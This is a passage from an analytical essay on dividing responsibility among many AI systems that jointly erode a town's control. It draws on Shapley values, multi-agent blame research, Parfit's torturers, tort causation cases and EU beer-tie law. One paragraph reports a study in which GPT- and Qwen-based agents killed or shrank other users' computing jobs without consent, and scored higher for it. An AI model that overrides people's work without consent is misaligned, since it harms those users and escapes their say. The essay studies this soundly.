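where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out system i, and |S| is the number of systems in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the systems in S arrive before i.

Two systems can be added in only two orders. If the harm, H, requires both systems, the second one added is charged for all of it. If either system alone is enough, the first one added is charged. Each system is first in one order and second in the other, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of H/2 in both cases, and the charges add up to H.

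In the town, every arrival removes one decision in every order, so each system's share of the lost decisions is 1. The residents lose their ability to change course when the forty-first system arrives, whichever system that is. Each of the fifty systems is forty-first in one-fiftieth of the orders, so its share of that loss is 1/50. These shares add up to one, unlike the degrees of responsibility of 1/10 described earlier, and the system that actually arrived forty-first has the same share as the others.

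Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a theorem showing that the Shapley value is the only method under which the agents' shares add up to the total, agents with equal effects get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions grow.

The Shapley value divides a total loss among the systems, but it does not settle which baseline that loss should be measured against. Someone still has to specify what the town would look like for every set S, including what rival sellers would do. If a rival would replace every missing system, the town loses fifty decisions even when S is empty, so the joint loss is zero and so is every share.

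The answer also depends on what counts as one participant. Suppose one company supplied ten of the fifty systems and the assessor treats the company as one participant. There are then 41 participants, and the company takes the residents below 60 in 10 of its 41 possible places in the order. Its share is 10/41, or about 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if its ten systems were counted separately.

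A system's share can also change when another system arrives later. With forty systems in the town, nobody has lost the ability to change course, so every system's share of that loss is zero. The next arrival raises each earlier system's share from 0 to 1/41. These shares are easy to calculate only because the systems are identical. If fifty systems differed, an exact answer could require calculating the loss for all 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of them, so assessors of large groups usually have to estimate the shares from a sample of the orders in which the systems could be added.

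### Dividing blame among agents

Dividing blame among agents raises a further problem if the blame is supposed to influence their conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted a method that never raises an agent's blame when that agent switches to a policy that helps the team and the other agents' policies stay the same. They proved that no method can guarantee this while also making the shares of blame add up to the total, treating equal agents equally and assigning no blame to an agent that never makes a difference.

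The experimenters tested the point in a grid world where one agent steers and another can override it for a fee. The overriding agent plans using a model of the steering agent, and the experimenters varied that model's accuracy. The overriding agent serves the team best when its model is correct, so a good incentive would give it the least blame in that case. The Shapley value gave it the least blame at a different level of accuracy. Removing one agent's error at a time did give the right incentive, but in the graph experiment the same method assigned blame equal to four times the shortfall and then assigned none.

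Their own compromise, called average participation, calculates how much each possible group could have improved the result. It splits that amount equally among the members who matter to at least one group, then averages over all groups. The blame it assigns never adds up to more than the total harm, and an agent that improves the result gets no extra blame as long as the same agents still matter. However, some of the harm is not assigned to anyone, and this share grows when an improvement needs more agents to cooperate. That is a serious drawback for a loss like the town's, which no system could have prevented alone.

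Unlike the baselines used so far, theirs is the best result the team could have achieved, so an agent can be blamed for failing to help as well as for doing damage. In the town, a bus-timetable system could then be blamed for not handing back decisions that other systems had taken over.

They also found that when the agents' policies were not fully known, using a best guess tended to over-blame agents, and more so as the uncertainty grew. The safer alternative assigns each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, but then the total blame assigned shrinks as the evidence gets worse. Companies judged by this method would have a reason to keep poor records.

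In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) isolate the part of an action's effect that comes through other agents' responses. In their main example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. A different recommendation might have led to a better outcome, but perhaps only because the clinician would have reacted differently. To isolate that part of the effect, they compare what happened with a hypothetical case in which the clinician acts as she would have after the other recommendation, but the AI's own actions stay the same. The two non-deployment rows in the town's table similarly differ in the rival's response.

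*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) grades responsibility for accidents in a robot fleet using records of the agents' messages. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, a program discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the rest, and checks the result by rerunning the incident without each suspected cause. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the accident, each gets a grade of 1/2, which matches the Shapley value. If both were necessary, each would get a grade of 1, because the grades are degrees of responsibility of the kind described earlier. In the simple incidents Du and Chen study, the test agrees with one that tort lawyers use for joint causes.

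Exact reruns need fixed software and a fixed environment. The method also can't detect influence that bypasses the recorded messages, and such influence matters a good deal for human control. If the residents forget how to draw up a bus timetable because a machine has done it for years, that loss won't appear in the messages.

### Robots that are harmless alone

The blame methods so far are retrospective. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) instead uses blame to change what robots do next. Each robot causes little or no harm alone. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor causes no problem, but several doing so at once block human workers from the corridor.

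Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for all the plans together, and an algorithm called RECON divides that penalty among the robots. Finally, each robot replans on its own, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

To set the shares, RECON asks how low robot i could have brought the joint penalty by changing only the relevant things under its control, such as the size of its shelf, with everything else the same. With R(s) for the actual joint penalty and R* for the largest possible one, it computes

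bᵢ = ½ [ R* + ε + R(s) − (lowest penalty within robot i's reach) ]

Bᵢ = R(s) · bᵢ / Σb

where Bᵢ is the robot's share and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last step forces the shares to add up to the joint penalty, so overdetermined harm does not vanish. Suppose three robots carry large shelves into a corridor that any two would block. No robot could have cleared it by switching to a small shelf, so removing one at a time would charge all three nothing. RECON charges each a third of the penalty.

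The formula can also assign blame to a robot that had nothing to do with the harm. If the penalty is at its maximum, and one robot could have eliminated it while another could have changed nothing, b is about R* for the first and R*/2 for the second, so the second gets a third of the blame. Under the Shapley value, it would get none if its presence never made a difference.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of the warehouse, a shared kitchen, and underwater robots that can damage coral when several carry chemical samples close to it. When half of the robots replanned, RECON and its variants consistently had lower penalties than the other methods. For 100 robots, basic RECON took about 4 minutes in the underwater simulation and 205 minutes in the kitchen.

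Another experiment used two real wheeled robots on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. When the robots ignored side effects, 40.33 per cent of the states they encountered were harmful. A version of the difference reward, a standard method that compares the team's result with and without each robot, barely reduced this share, to 38.86 per cent. Giving each robot a mixture of its own reward and concern for others raised it to 46.83 per cent. A version of RECON that also learned from imagined alternatives lowered it to 10.33 per cent.

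The test used only two robots, and the monitor relies on its designers or human feedback to specify in advance which combinations are harmful and how harmful they are. RECON also would not have prevented the takeover in the town, because it puts the task first. The robots can finish their work while avoiding one another in a corridor, but a system whose task is to run the bus timetable can't do that task without taking over the decision.

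### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate AI agent against a baseline in which a single agent, the coordinator, serves all the users. The baseline keeps the same users and the same requests, so the comparison isolates the loss caused by dividing the work among agents that represent different people.

They ran 77 scenarios with up to five current models. In one environment, researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible value with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. The coordinators reached 64 and 32 per cent, and teams that could not exchange messages reached 7 and 2 per cent. When Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did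 anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

The gap was smaller when programmers' agents competed to get code into a release before a deadline. There the teams reached 81 and 78 per cent of the best possible value, while the coordinators reached 92 and 93 per cent. In a third environment, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member made a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often committed the group before the message entered its context (the text it works from).

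Messages did not always help. In a fully booked clinic where agents had to fit in urgent patients, Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not message each other directly had a success rate of 81.0 per cent, against 69.5 per cent for teams with direct messages. Clearer instructions made more difference. When the researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. The coordinator's result is therefore a reference point that separate agents can exceed, and some of the measured shortfall from working separately came from the instructions.

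Much depends on what the researchers score. In the computing environment, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score measured the value of completed work and not whether people had kept a say in what happened to their jobs. (Another AI model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.)

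For the same reason, a coordinator would be a poor baseline for human control. If a single system made all 50 of the town's automated decisions, the buses might connect better with the school day, but the residents would still control only the other 50. Measured against that baseline, the 50 separate systems would have taken no control away.

### What each method has to know

The methods differ greatly in how much they require an assessor or a designer to know about the other systems.

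| Method | Information needed about the other systems |
|---|---|
| Indifference, as with Alice and Bob | how to identify the worlds in which they are active, but not what they do there |
| Moving baseline with a running total | the state of the world before and after each arrival |
| Removing one system at a time | which others are present, and whether they would respond |
| Shapley value | the loss for every combination of systems, or for a large sample |
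| Average participation, from Triantafyllou and colleagues | a model of the environment and every agent's policy, or a range of plausible policies |
| Audita, from Du and Chen | a signed record of every message, and software that can rerun the incident |
| RECON, from Rustagi and Saisubramanian | every robot's state, and the penalty for each relevant combination |
| Coordinator, from Paliskara and colleagues | every user's request, and the results of both arrangements |

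A company selling one product to the town knows about as much as Alice does. It can truthfully report that its system takes over a single decision, but it may not know how many others the residents have already given up. The town hall signs all the contracts, so it could easily keep a running total. If all the systems were identical, the hall could calculate the joint loss and every Shapley share from that total and the threshold of 60. With real systems, it would also have to learn which decisions depend on one another, and no single seller has that information.

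## When no single contributor makes the difference: Parfit's torturers and liability for joint harm

The Shapley value assigns each of the town's fifty systems one-fiftieth of the residents' lost ability to change course. A supplier could fairly ask why it should be held responsible for any of that loss, since the residents would have lost the ability even without its system. Moral philosophers and courts have both dealt with this defence, usually in cases about pollution, dust or drugs.

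### Parfit's harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. Every day each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any one turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Parfit then changes the case so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

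The torturers seem to act as wrongly as before, but it is hard to explain why. The usual account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares the victim with and without the act, and it doesn't help here. If pain cannot get worse by an amount too small to notice, then on this account none of the torturers harms anyone.

Parfit has a simpler case with the same difficulty. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If X had not fired, the man would still have died, and the same is true of Y, so on the comparative account neither of them harmed him. The man's death is an overdetermined harm, meaning that it had more contributors than were needed to cause it. The town's loss of its ability to change course is also overdetermined, with nine more contributors than were needed.

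Parfit kept the comparative account and added the principle that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He applied this to the torturers on the conditions that they cause suffering if enough of them act, that they cause the most suffering if all of them act, and that each knows this and believes enough of the others will act. The belief condition matters for the town because it would excuse a supplier that had good reason to think few other systems were coming.

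He also considered an explanation that doesn't involve groups. If pain can get worse by an imperceptible amount, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one. To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagined a torturer who comes to work alone on a day when the victims already feel, from natural causes, about as much pain as five hundred turns would produce. Pressing the button has the same effect as on an ordinary day, but there is no group. Parfit was inclined to think the man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he based his argument on what the group does together.

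Four years later, in an unfinished draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took this back and argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of what groups do. He separated what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Given all the facts, neither gunman acted wrongly by himself, although the two together did. But each is to blame if he had reason to believe that his own shot would kill. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made the other's shot more likely.

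In the hardest version, the two men have no agreement, and each is certain that the other will fire. Parfit thought blame here might depend on their motives, such as a wish to shield each other from responsibility. A supplier is in much the same position if it feels certain that the town will fill all fifty places whatever the supplier does.

### The expected cost of one act

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan also wants to judge each act by its own effects. He describes thousands of factories whose chimneys scatter toxins so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. The combined toxins make many people ill, but each owner can claim that a single molecule affects nobody's health. Kagan believes cases like this are usually misdescribed, and that individual acts do make a difference in the sense that matters.

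His best-known argument, which Hedden quotes at length in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, is about buying chicken. Suppose a shop orders another T chickens after every T sales, rather than one after each sale. Most purchases then change nothing, but a shopper who has no idea how close the next order is has a 1 in T chance of triggering it. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore that of ordering (1/T) × T chickens, or one chicken.

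In the town, let L stand for how bad it is to lose the ability to change course. A supplier's system makes the difference only if exactly forty others are in use. If the supplier thinks every number of others from 0 to 49 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1/50 and the expected harm is L/50, the same as the Shapley value. If it thinks each of the other forty-nine has an independent 80 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance rises to about 14 per cent and the expected harm is about seven times as high. At 99 per cent, the chance falls to about one in 700 million. So the argument counts heavily against a supplier while the outcome is in doubt, and hardly at all once everyone else is nearly certain to go ahead.

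Budolfson (2018) raised a similar objection. In his example, which Hedden discusses, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets his neighbour burn the rest as fuel. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that buying one more shirt won't change how many he prints. The spare shirts are a buffer, and Budolfson argues that buffers in real supply chains make the expected effect of one purchase much smaller than the average effect.

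Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds without removing them. Wider gaps between thresholds make each purchase less likely to trigger a change, but the change may be larger when it comes. Effects can also take years to appear, as when lower profits discourage people from going into cattle farming. He concedes that nobody can prove in advance that the expected harm will always be high enough to make the act wrong, because it depends on what the person knows. A buyer who knew every threshold and everyone else's plans would nearly always find that her own purchase changed nothing. This is a problem for the town, because a more accurate running total at the hall would make it easier for most suppliers to show that the expected harm from their own system was close to zero.

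The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls the general difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm, made a deeper objection in her 2011 reply to Kagan. She doubted that there has to be a triggering act. Someone can remove a heap of sand grain by grain without there being one grain whose removal stops it from being a heap. Similarly, a pain might grow from mild to severe without getting worse at any single step. If no act is a trigger, nobody has a chance of performing one. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a blog post from 2013, argues instead that either many of the acts each make a small difference or a few of them trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. But *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky remained sceptical of expected value, because it offers each person only a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance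 of making a tiny one.

Hedden accepts part of each view. If every outcome in a series is exactly as good as the one before, the last must be exactly as good as the first. So a slide from a good outcome to a bad one must include at least one step between outcomes that are not equally good. But that step need not make things worse, because two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. People often see two very different careers this way.

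Some losses of control may be like this. Residents who give up their say over the bus timetable in return for punctual buses may be neither better nor worse off, but fifty such exchanges could leave them clearly worse off than when they started. Hedden argues that a theory that judges acts by their consequences can still forbid most such steps if it has a suitable rule for choosing between options on a par.

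### Who belongs to the group?

Another answer is that the group does the harm. Neil Feit and other philosophers call this plural harm, meaning that several acts can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. This view fits the joint baseline well because both treat the fifty systems as a group.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. The man X and Y shot would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore limited the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

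This excludes Astaire, but Parfit saw that it doesn't pick out a single group when there are more contributors than needed. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and five people stand on it. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. In the town, any ten systems form such a group, because removing ten brings the residents back to 60 decisions. There are more than ten billion such groups among the fifty systems, and each system belongs to a fifth of them. An assessor could count everyone who belongs to at least one smallest group, which would include all fifty systems and still exclude Astaire.

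By 1988 Parfit had come to think that any workable definition of the group depends on the effects of single acts. If a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert, someone who adds a pint when the cart is already full behaves just as the others did, but the men get no more to drink. To leave that person out, we have to ask which acts had real effects, and then we are no longer relying on the group for the explanation. Kagan adds that even if a group has a duty, it isn't clear whether each member inherits it, or what she should do if it conflicts with a duty of her own.

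Giving each contributor an equal share has a different problem. If Parfit's five rescuers save a hundred miners, each one's share is twenty lives. Suppose one of the five could have gone elsewhere and saved ten people alone. If he compared shares, he would stay with the group because twenty is more than ten. The ten people would then die needlessly, since the other four could have saved the miners without him. The Shapley value also gives each rescuer twenty lives, so it can be a poor guide to what to do next even if it divides a bill fairly.

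The town's last nine suppliers could also base a defence on the full water cart. Parfit held that nobody has a moral reason to join a helpful group that is already large enough. The forty-second supplier might argue that the residents had already lost their ability to change course, so its system did no further damage. But after forty-one arrivals, the residents needed to remove only one system to get that ability back, and after fifty they need to remove ten. The late arrivals made the loss much harder to reverse, and an assessor who records only whether the residents can change course would miss this.

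### How tort lawyers replaced the but-for test

Tort law is the part of civil law that makes people pay for wrongful injuries. Its usual test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. Courts found long ago that this test fails when more than one cause was enough to produce the injury. In one American case, two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed. In another, two noisy motorcycles passed on either side of a wagon and the horse bolted. Wright (2001) explains in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, therefore added a second test, under which a force can be a cause if it was enough by itself.

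That covers the fires but not *Warren v Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904. Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench made a property downstream useless. Each owner's discharge was too small to do any damage alone, and removing any one apparently would not have helped. The court still held them responsible: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

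Wright defends a broader test, which he developed from the work of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). To apply it, a court looks for sets of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the injury. If even one such set would not have been enough without the condition under review, that condition was a cause.

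Suppose the discharges of any twelve mills were just enough to make the stench unbearable. Each mill's discharge was then a necessary part of some sufficient set of twelve, so each of the twenty-six mills contributed.

Any forty-one of the town's systems are enough to leave the residents with 59 decisions. One such set is the bus-timetable system and any forty others. Without the bus system, the residents would hold 60 decisions, so it was necessary for that set to be sufficient and was a cause of their lost ability to change course. The same reasoning applies to each of the other forty-nine systems. It doesn't apply to a system that the town bought and never switched on, because any set that is sufficient with that system is also sufficient without it.

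However, the order of arrival can matter. Wright explains that if the first fire has already destroyed the house when the second arrives, the second did not cause the destruction. A court would have to define the injury as carefully as the baseline, because the definition determines whether the town's last nine systems resemble the late fire. If the injury is the event of falling below 60 decisions, the first forty-one systems caused it and the other nine came too late. If the injury is the residents' continuing inability to change course, all fifty systems now help to sustain it, as the mills together sustained the stench.

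In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West recommends the test to Scottish judges, although he found no sign that American courts use it by name. He thinks a good test of causation should limit who is liable, give consistent answers and be fair to the injured person. The town is a hard case for the first requirement because all fifty suppliers qualify under the test.

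Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, would limit liability mostly by asking, separately from causation, how far a person who caused an injury should be legally responsible for it. One limit they describe applies when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody was responsible. A supplier might invoke this limit if a flood would have closed the town's offices anyway, but it could hardly do so on the grounds that forty-nine other suppliers were equally at fault.

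### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test identifies causes but does not grade them. *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, provides a measure that does. This measure gives each of the fifty systems a degree of responsibility of 1/10, because nine others would have to be removed before that one became decisive.

The degree falls as the number of spare contributors rises. With exactly forty-one systems in the town, each has a degree of 1. If AI took over all 100 decisions, each system's degree would be 1/60, even though the residents would then have no say in anything. A supplier that had to pay in proportion to its degree would therefore benefit when competitors arrived. The degree is still useful for showing how many systems the residents would have to remove to undo the loss.

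### Four court cases

Courts have had to turn this kind of reasoning into sums of money, and they have done so in very different ways.

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis from years of breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer could not have prevented that dust. The rest came from swing grinders whose dust extraction the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found the employer liable even though nobody could show that the steelworker would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. In a passage quoted in the campaign group Plan B's survey of causation law, Lord Reid reasoned that the disease came from all the dust, so the question was whether the grinder dust had made a material contribution. Any contribution that was more than trivial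 counted as material.

The judges made the employer pay full damages, although it was at fault for only the smaller part of the dust. West objects that the word "material" is so vague that judges can decide by intuition. In the town, one decision in fifty is probably more than trivial, but a court that set the threshold slightly higher would clear all fifty suppliers. Significance thresholds in competition law carry the same risk.

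The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in the Covid-19 insurance case described earlier. *Of Climate Change, Quantum Physics and Causation* (Briscoe, 2022) reports that the majority accepted that an event could be a cause of a business's losses in combination with many others, even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The judges drew on the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who gives the example of three people pushing a car over a cliff. One of them still counts as a cause even if the other two could have managed without him and he could not have moved the car alone.

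In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the problem was instead identifying who had made the product. The plaintiff claimed injuries from DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. Plan B recounts that about 200 companies had made the drug, that she could not tell which of them had made her mother's pills, and that only five were defendants. The Supreme Court of California held that each defendant should pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. The plaintiff had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. The court later confirmed that each company owed only its own share, so victims bear the shares of companies they cannot sue.

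In *Sindell*, only one company had made the pills that injured any particular person, so the problem was uncertainty about which company it was, rather than too many causes. Wright and Puppe describe this kind of liability as second-best justice for situations in which nobody can prove who caused what. They note that New York's highest court went further and made DES companies pay even if they could show that they had not supplied the plaintiff's family. In the town, everyone knows which system took which decision, so the original reason for the rule doesn't apply. Shares could still be calculated in the same way, and a company that supplied ten of the fifty systems would pay 20 per cent of the damages.

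*Paroline v United States* (2014) is closer to Parfit's torturers case. A woman's uncle had sexually abused her when she was a child, and thousands of people had since traded images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images that included two of her. She asked for about $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs, most of which she would have faced even if Paroline had never seen the images. One lower court awarded her nothing, but an appeal court held Paroline liable for the whole sum.

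The US Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four. The majority said that a strict but-for test would leave her with nothing because so many people had wronged her, but it also thought it unfair to charge one man for the acts of thousands. It told trial judges to set an amount, neither severe nor token, that reflected the offender's relative role, taking into account how many offenders there were and whether he had distributed the images. Three of the dissenting judges saw no way to calculate an award under the statute and would have given her nothing, while the fourth would have made Paroline liable for all her losses. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender.

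In *Lliuya v RWE*, a Peruvian farmer sued a German energy company over the danger that a glacial lake would flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay a fraction of the cost of protecting it equal to the company's share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He put that share at 0.47 per cent, which made the claim worth about €17,000. A later estimate put it at 0.38 per cent. In 2016 a court in Essen dismissed the claim. In the translation that Briscoe quotes, the court reasoned that emissions from countless sources mix and alter one another, so nobody could trace a linear chain from one source to one item of damage.

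The appeal court in Hamm disagreed about the law in 2025, holding that a large emitter could in principle be liable for a proportionate share of the cost of protecting property, even on the other side of the world. The farmer still lost, because the court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1 per cent, which the court considered too low.

The results would be very different if courts applied these rules to a company that had supplied one of the town's fifty systems.

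| Case | How the court sized the share | What the supplier would owe |
|---|---|---|
| *Bonnington* | the full damages, once the contribution was more than trivial | the whole loss |
| *Sindell* | share of the market | 2 per cent of the loss |
| *Paroline* | the judge's estimate of the offender's relative role | an amount between a token and a severe sum |
| *Lliuya* | share of world emissions, in principle | 2 per cent of the cost of prevention, if the danger were great enough |

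### Applying the rules to lost control

The courts in these cases relaxed the test of causation but kept other requirements that a claim about lost control might not meet. The employer in *Bonnington* had broken a legal duty, the plaintiff in *Sindell* accused the drug companies of negligence, and Paroline had committed a crime. If the residents approved all fifty systems and each works properly, it is hard to say what any supplier did wrong. A claim under German property law, like the one in *Lliuya*, doesn't require fault, but the owner must still show an interference that the law doesn't oblige him to tolerate, and the residents had agreed to each takeover.

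The plaintiffs also needed an injury or a serious threat of one. When the tenth system arrives, the residents still hold 90 decisions. No set of existing systems is sufficient to end their ability to change course, so under the NESS test nobody has caused that loss. A claim about future loss would probably fail, as the farmer's did, unless the residents could show that thirty-one more systems were likely to follow.

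Courts have sometimes acted earlier against a small contributor. Plan B describes the *Urgenda* case of 2015, in which a Dutch court held that the Netherlands had a duty to cut its emissions although it produced only 0.42 per cent of the world's total. In *Massachusetts v EPA*, the US Supreme Court likewise refused to excuse a regulator on the ground that its contribution to global warming was small. But both cases concerned the duties of governments, which can regulate many emitters at once. An order against one of the town's suppliers would not restore the residents' ability to change course. Damages would return decisions to the residents only if they could use the money to take them back.

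The hardest problem is enforcement, because losing control can stop courts from working or keep people from using them. Climate change doesn't stop judges from sitting, and the dust in a steelworker's lungs doesn't prevent him from hiring a lawyer. But to fight fifty lawsuits, the residents would need much the same money, staff and votes that they lack once they hold fewer than 60 decisions. While they can still sue effectively, they haven't yet lost the ability they would be suing over, and once they have lost it, they may be unable to sue. A court outside the town could help them, as a court in Germany was able to hear a farmer from Peru, but only if the people who run that court have kept control of it.

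## Beer supply contracts in European competition law

Under European competition law, a contract can be void while it is still running, before the damage is complete. The law also has a settled way of handling harm that many small contracts cause together. The leading case began as a dispute over a pub tenant's deposit.

### A tied pub in Frankfurt

In May 1985 the brewery Henninger Bräu let a pub in Frankfurt to Stergios Delimitis. The lease required him to buy beer from the brewery and soft drinks from its subsidiaries. He had to buy at least 132 hectolitres of beer a year or pay a penalty. He ended the contract in December 1986. The brewery claimed he still owed it DM 6,032.15 and kept that sum from his deposit. He sued, arguing that the contract was void because it restricted competition. The Frankfurt appeal court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice, the highest court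 of what is now the European Union. The Court of Justice answered them in *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991).

Taken alone, the contract closed almost none of the market to other breweries. A new brewery that could not sell to this pub could try the one next door. Both parties also gained from such deals, since the publican got premises or a cheap loan and the brewery got a guaranteed outlet.

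But many German pubs had similar contracts. The Frankfurt court mentioned about 60 per cent. A newcomer needs a minimum number of outlets before a distribution system pays for itself, so it stays out of the market if too few pubs are free to buy its beer. Freeing one more pub would not change that. The town's residents are in the same position when they hold 50 decisions and need 60.

### The two-step test

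The Court of Justice held that such a contract breaks the law only if it meets two conditions, which a court takes in order.

The court first considers whether all the similar contracts in the market, whichever brewery made them, together make it hard for newcomers to enter or for small rivals to grow. It looks at how many pubs have such contracts, how long the contracts last and how much beer they cover. Even a high number of such pubs is not enough to prove this, because a newcomer might buy an existing brewery along with its pubs, open new pubs, or sell through independent wholesalers. If the contracts together do not make it hard to enter or grow, none of them is unlawful on this ground.

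If the contracts together close the market, the court asks how much this brewery's contracts contribute. Only breweries that contribute appreciably are responsible, and the other breweries' contracts remain lawful. The court counts all the pubs tied to the brewery and to any group it belongs to, so a brewery cannot defend its contracts one at a time. The court also considers how long the contracts last, because a small brewery that ties its pubs for many years may contribute as much as a larger one that regularly releases them.

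The first step comes close to using a joint baseline, because it concerns the effect of all the contracts together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on vertical restraints* (2022), which cover agreements between suppliers and their customers, describe the ordinary comparison as one between the market with an agreement's restrictions and the market without them. If every other contract is held fixed, that comparison could clear each brewery in turn.

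The first step also deals with the fact that the residents agreed to every system, which was a difficulty for the tort claims. The European Commission accepts that a customer may benefit from an exclusive contract, because the supplier has to offer something in return, but it warns against concluding that all such contracts together are good for customers.

### How small is insignificant?

The Court of Justice set no figure for an appreciable contribution. The Commission supplied one in its *de minimis* notice, which lists agreements it regards as too minor to restrict competition appreciably. The usual market share ceilings are 10 per cent for agreements between competitors and 15 per cent for other agreements. Jones Day's *EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements* (2014), a law firm's summary of the current version, explains that the ceiling drops to 5 per cent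 where several suppliers have parallel networks of agreements. A supplier with no more than 5 per cent of the market generally does not count as a significant contributor. The Commission also considers it unlikely that the networks will close a market if they cover less than 30 per cent of it in total.

The 5 per cent figure goes back at least to the 2001 notice, which EU Monitor reproduces, and the Commission used both figures again in its 2022 guidelines. These figures are rules of thumb, and national courts may depart from them. For retail markets where every supplier's share is below 30 per cent, the guidelines set the coverage level at 40 per cent instead.

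In theory, twenty suppliers with 5 per cent each could tie up an entire market without any of them counting as a significant contributor. Real markets are usually more concentrated. In *Colin Arthur Roberts and Valérie Ann Roberts v Commission* (2001), a case about a Bedfordshire pub, the judges noted that four national brewers supplied 78 per cent of Britain's beer by the mid-1990s.

An example in the guidelines shows why the threshold makes sense in such a market. The market leader ties retailers accounting for 36 per cent of the market, and ten smaller rivals together tie another 10 per cent. If the authorities act only against the leader, the rivals' contracts tie just 10 per cent, which leaves plenty of retailers for a newcomer to supply.

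### Ice-cream freezers in Ireland

HB, a subsidiary of Unilever, gave Irish shops free freezers on condition that the freezers held only HB ice cream. When Mars entered the market in 1989, many shops put its ice cream in HB's freezers. HB demanded that the shops stop and won an injunction against Mars in 1990. The share of shops stocking Mars ice cream then fell from 42 per cent to less than 20 per cent.

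In 1998 the Commission ruled against the condition in shops where all the freezers came from HB. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the decision in 2003 (*Van den Bergh Foods Ltd v Commission of the European Communities*).

For the first step, the judges considered every manufacturer's freezers. About 83 per cent of shops had freezers with a condition like HB's, and 87 per cent of shopkeepers thought it uneconomic to make room for another freezer. For the second, they looked at HB alone, which had 89 per cent of the market and supplied the only freezers in 40 per cent of shops. The judges agreed with HB that the 40 per cent figure was not enough by itself, since it left most shops open. But combined with the other manufacturers' networks and the difficulty of entering the market, it led them to find that HB contributed significantly.

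HB argued that the correct figure was 6 per cent, because the count should include only shops that wanted to change supplier and could not. The dispute was about the baseline, because HB took the shopkeepers' wishes as given, whereas the Court of First Instance held that the condition itself distorted their choices. The court cited Irish supermarkets, which had no such conditions and sold rival brands alongside HB's, as evidence of what the shopkeepers might otherwise have done. Another manufacturer, Richmond, had 24 per cent of the market in the United Kingdom, where distribution worked differently, but only 2 per cent in Ireland.

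Such comparisons are rough, because the two countries differ in other ways, but they make a joint baseline less speculative. An assessor could similarly compare the town with a neighbouring one that had bought no AI systems. Asking residents whether they want to make these decisions again would be less reliable, since after years without a say in the bus timetable they may have stopped caring about it.

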